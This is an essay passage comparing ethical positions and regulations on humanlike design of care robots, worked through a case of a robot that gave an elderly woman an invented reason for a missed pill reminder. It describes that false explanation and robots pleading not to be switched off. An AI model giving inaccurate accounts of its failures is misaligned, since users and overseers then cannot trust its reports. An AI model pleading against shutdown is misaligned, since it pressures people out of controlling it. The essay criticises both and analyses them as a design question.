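Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who studies AI ethics, wants robots to be plainly tools. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that robots should not be treated as persons because people own them and remain responsible for them. In *The Aesthetics of Humanoid Robot Design*, Litwack (2025) quotes her later argument that democracy would mean nothing if programs were citizens. An ape takes decades to grow, but a company can easily copy a program, so somebody could buy more citizens than there are humans.

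This is a good reason not to give robots votes, but a much weaker reason not to give them friendly faces. Bryson's better argument for plain design is that people who respond to a robot as a person then come to think they owe it what they owe a person. Her word "slaves" also invites Nyholm's objection about symbolic slavery, which she can avoid only if the robot does not look like a person.

In 2015, the roboticist Alan Winfield called it unethical to build a robot that looks human but "is not much smarter than a washing machine". Language models have since made robots far better at conversation, so the gap between their looks and intelligence has narrowed, but they may be no closer to having feelings. Litwack proposes a one- to two-year moratorium on androids that are hard to tell from humans, to allow public discussion. The moratorium would leave the woman's care robot on sale unless it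 looked almost exactly like a person.

Nyholm begins with the human mind, which evolved long before robots existed. People readily attribute minds to things, form quick impressions that conflict with their considered judgements, and avoid effort when they can. As Durt explains, Nyholm concludes that people must adapt either robots to human minds or their minds to robots. Durt agrees but finds this too general to settle particular cases. He adds that adapting to a robot may just mean learning what it can do.

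In the case of the missed reminder, adapting the woman's mind would mean teaching her not to rely on the robot's explanations, while adapting the robot would mean making them reliable. Adapting the robot is safer, because the woman would have to remember the lesson on the mornings when she is upset or tired. Nyholm's advice to build humanoids only when they bring a clear and morally significant benefit also leaves most of the work to designers.

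*The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (Schwitzgebel and Sebo, 2025) argues that an artificial being should evoke emotional reactions that fit its capacities and moral status. On this view, designers should avoid making people grieve for a robot that feels nothing, or making a robot that can suffer look like an ordinary appliance. Companies can follow this policy fairly easily for simple machines, but it is much harder when experts disagree about whether a machine is conscious, because nobody then knows which reaction would fit.

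In his 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warns that systems that seem conscious but are not could soon persuade many users to campaign for AI rights. He wants companies to present AI only as AI, and to avoid features that suggest it feels shame or jealousy or wants to go on existing.

Suleyman and Schwitzgebel would give much the same advice about today's care robot, but they would disagree about some possible machines. If a later robot could suffer, removing every sign of suffering would hide a moral fact that its owner needed to know. Suleyman sees no evidence that current systems are conscious. His policy is sensible as long as robots are not conscious, but it requires some way to find out if that changes, and a robot's conversation could no longer provide a hint once those signs were removed.

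Lemaignan and colleagues care more about whether people know when to trust a robot than about whether it resembles a person. They want designers to show a robot's limits, its uncertainty and who controls it, and companies to train users. They also recommend involving future users in the design, since some older people who live alone find companion robots infantilising and undignified. Don Norman, a design theorist whom Litwack quotes, sees no moral problem with humanlike agents as long as nobody is deceived, but thinks people who would rather not have one should get a choice.

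### What rules and standards require

Current rules mostly require companies to disclose that a machine is a machine. The British EPSRC principles of robotics, drawn up for a research funding council, apply to robots directly. Under the fourth, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and their machine nature should be transparent. The wording leaves it unclear whether a deceptive robot is acceptable if it exploits no one. The principles are not law, so companies can ignore them without penalty.

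BS 8611, a British standard revised in 2023, is also written for robots. It advises designers to check for ethical hazards, including deception and unnecessary anthropomorphism, much as they would for physical hazards such as sharp edges. As a guide, it recommends precautions but does not require them.

IEEE 7001, an international standard from 2021, covers autonomous systems, including both robots and software. It sets out levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. At the higher levels for users, a system can explain on request what it has just done. The woman needed such an explanation after the missed reminder, but the standard does not require companies to reach that level.

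Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has legally required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A July amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but not this duty. The Act covers AI systems with or without bodies, so it includes a care robot that runs on a language model.

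Article 50 would do little for the woman, however. She can see that her robot is a machine, so its manufacturer may not have to tell her anything. She is wrong about why the reminder failed, but the article does not require an AI system to explain itself truthfully. It also does not cover a human operator whom people mistake for an AI. Article 5 bans systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, but a single invented excuse would probably not meet that standard.

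China's rules on humanlike AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It required providers to tell users that they were talking to AI, remind them after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. The draft defined these services by what they do, not by device, so it would seem to cover a talking companion robot but not a robot vacuum cleaner.

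Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that repeated reminders would prevent attachment, and fear they could spoil the comfort that a therapeutic robot gives. The funerals for AIBO support their doubt. Sharkey and Sharkey would rather make manufacturers prove that a robot does no psychological harm, as drug companies must test their products. They would prohibit robots for babies, young children and vulnerable older people until a company produced convincing evidence of benefit. This would protect people better than a label does, but it would delay useful robots and favour large companies that can afford trials.

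### The care robot, cue by cue

The policies differ less on the care robot than their general statements suggest. None of them discusses this robot, so the table shows how their advice would apply to it.

| Cue | Bryson | Nyholm | Schwitzgebel | Suleyman | Lemaignan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Leave it off | Only for a clear benefit | Too plain to evoke pity | No display of feelings | Show when it is sensing |
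| Name | A product name | Harmless if she knows what it is | Nothing that suggests a person | Fine if it presents itself as AI | Let her choose |
| "I" | Avoid it | Teach her what it refers to | For functions, not feelings | For functions, not feelings | Make clear who is in control |
| Apology | Report a fault | Match the words to the fault | No sound of guilt | No claim of guilt | Admit the fault and any uncertainty |
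| Stated reasons | Only from the log | Only from the log | Only from the log | Only from the log | Only from the log, with uncertainty |
| Protest at being switched off | Remove it | Remove it | Remove it unless the robot has moral claims | Remove it | Say what will stop working |

A face helps a user see when the robot is listening and what it is referring to. It may also lead the user to believe that the robot sees whatever its eyes point at and nothing else. Danaher notes that painted eyes are not evidence of sight, and a camera in the robot's chest may keep recording after its head turns away. Designers could put the camera behind the eyes and cover it when the eyes close. A robot without a face could use a light to show when it is listening, but the light would not show what it is referring to.

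A name is useful for calling the robot from another room, and by itself it misleads people very little, since people also name cars and boats. But it may suggest that the robot is still the same individual after the company has erased its memory or replaced its language model. If a user would care about that, the company should tell them before making the change.

The word "I" is convenient, but it suggests that a single speaker knows what the whole machine is doing. The language model that generates the robot's speech may have no access to the schedule that sends reminders, and on some days a remote employee may be speaking. "The reminder schedule is offline" is clumsier than "I forgot" but helps the user find the fault. The robot can still harmlessly say "I can't hear you."

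The apology is worth keeping in some form, because it acknowledges that something went wrong and that it mattered to her. A hurt voice falsely suggests that the robot regrets its failure and so will try harder. The robot could say, "Sorry, last night's reminder failed", and offer to report the fault to the manufacturer. The manufacturer would then be apologising through the robot, and could be held responsible for acting on the apology.

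The robot's stated reason matters most because the user will rely on it to prevent the next failure, and if the reason is invented, she may miss another pill. Removing explanations would not solve the problem, since people who cannot explain a machine's behaviour tend to attribute human motives to it. If the log doesn't show what happened, the robot should say that the cause is unknown.

A protest at being switched off can contain useful information. "If you switch me off now, you won't get your eight o'clock reminder" gives the woman a reason to wait. "Please don't, I'm frightened" invites her to believe that the robot will suffer, and some people hesitated to switch off even the small Nao robot when it begged. Only Schwitzgebel's policy allows such a plea, and only from a machine that really had something to lose. The woman's robot can give its warning once and should then switch off.
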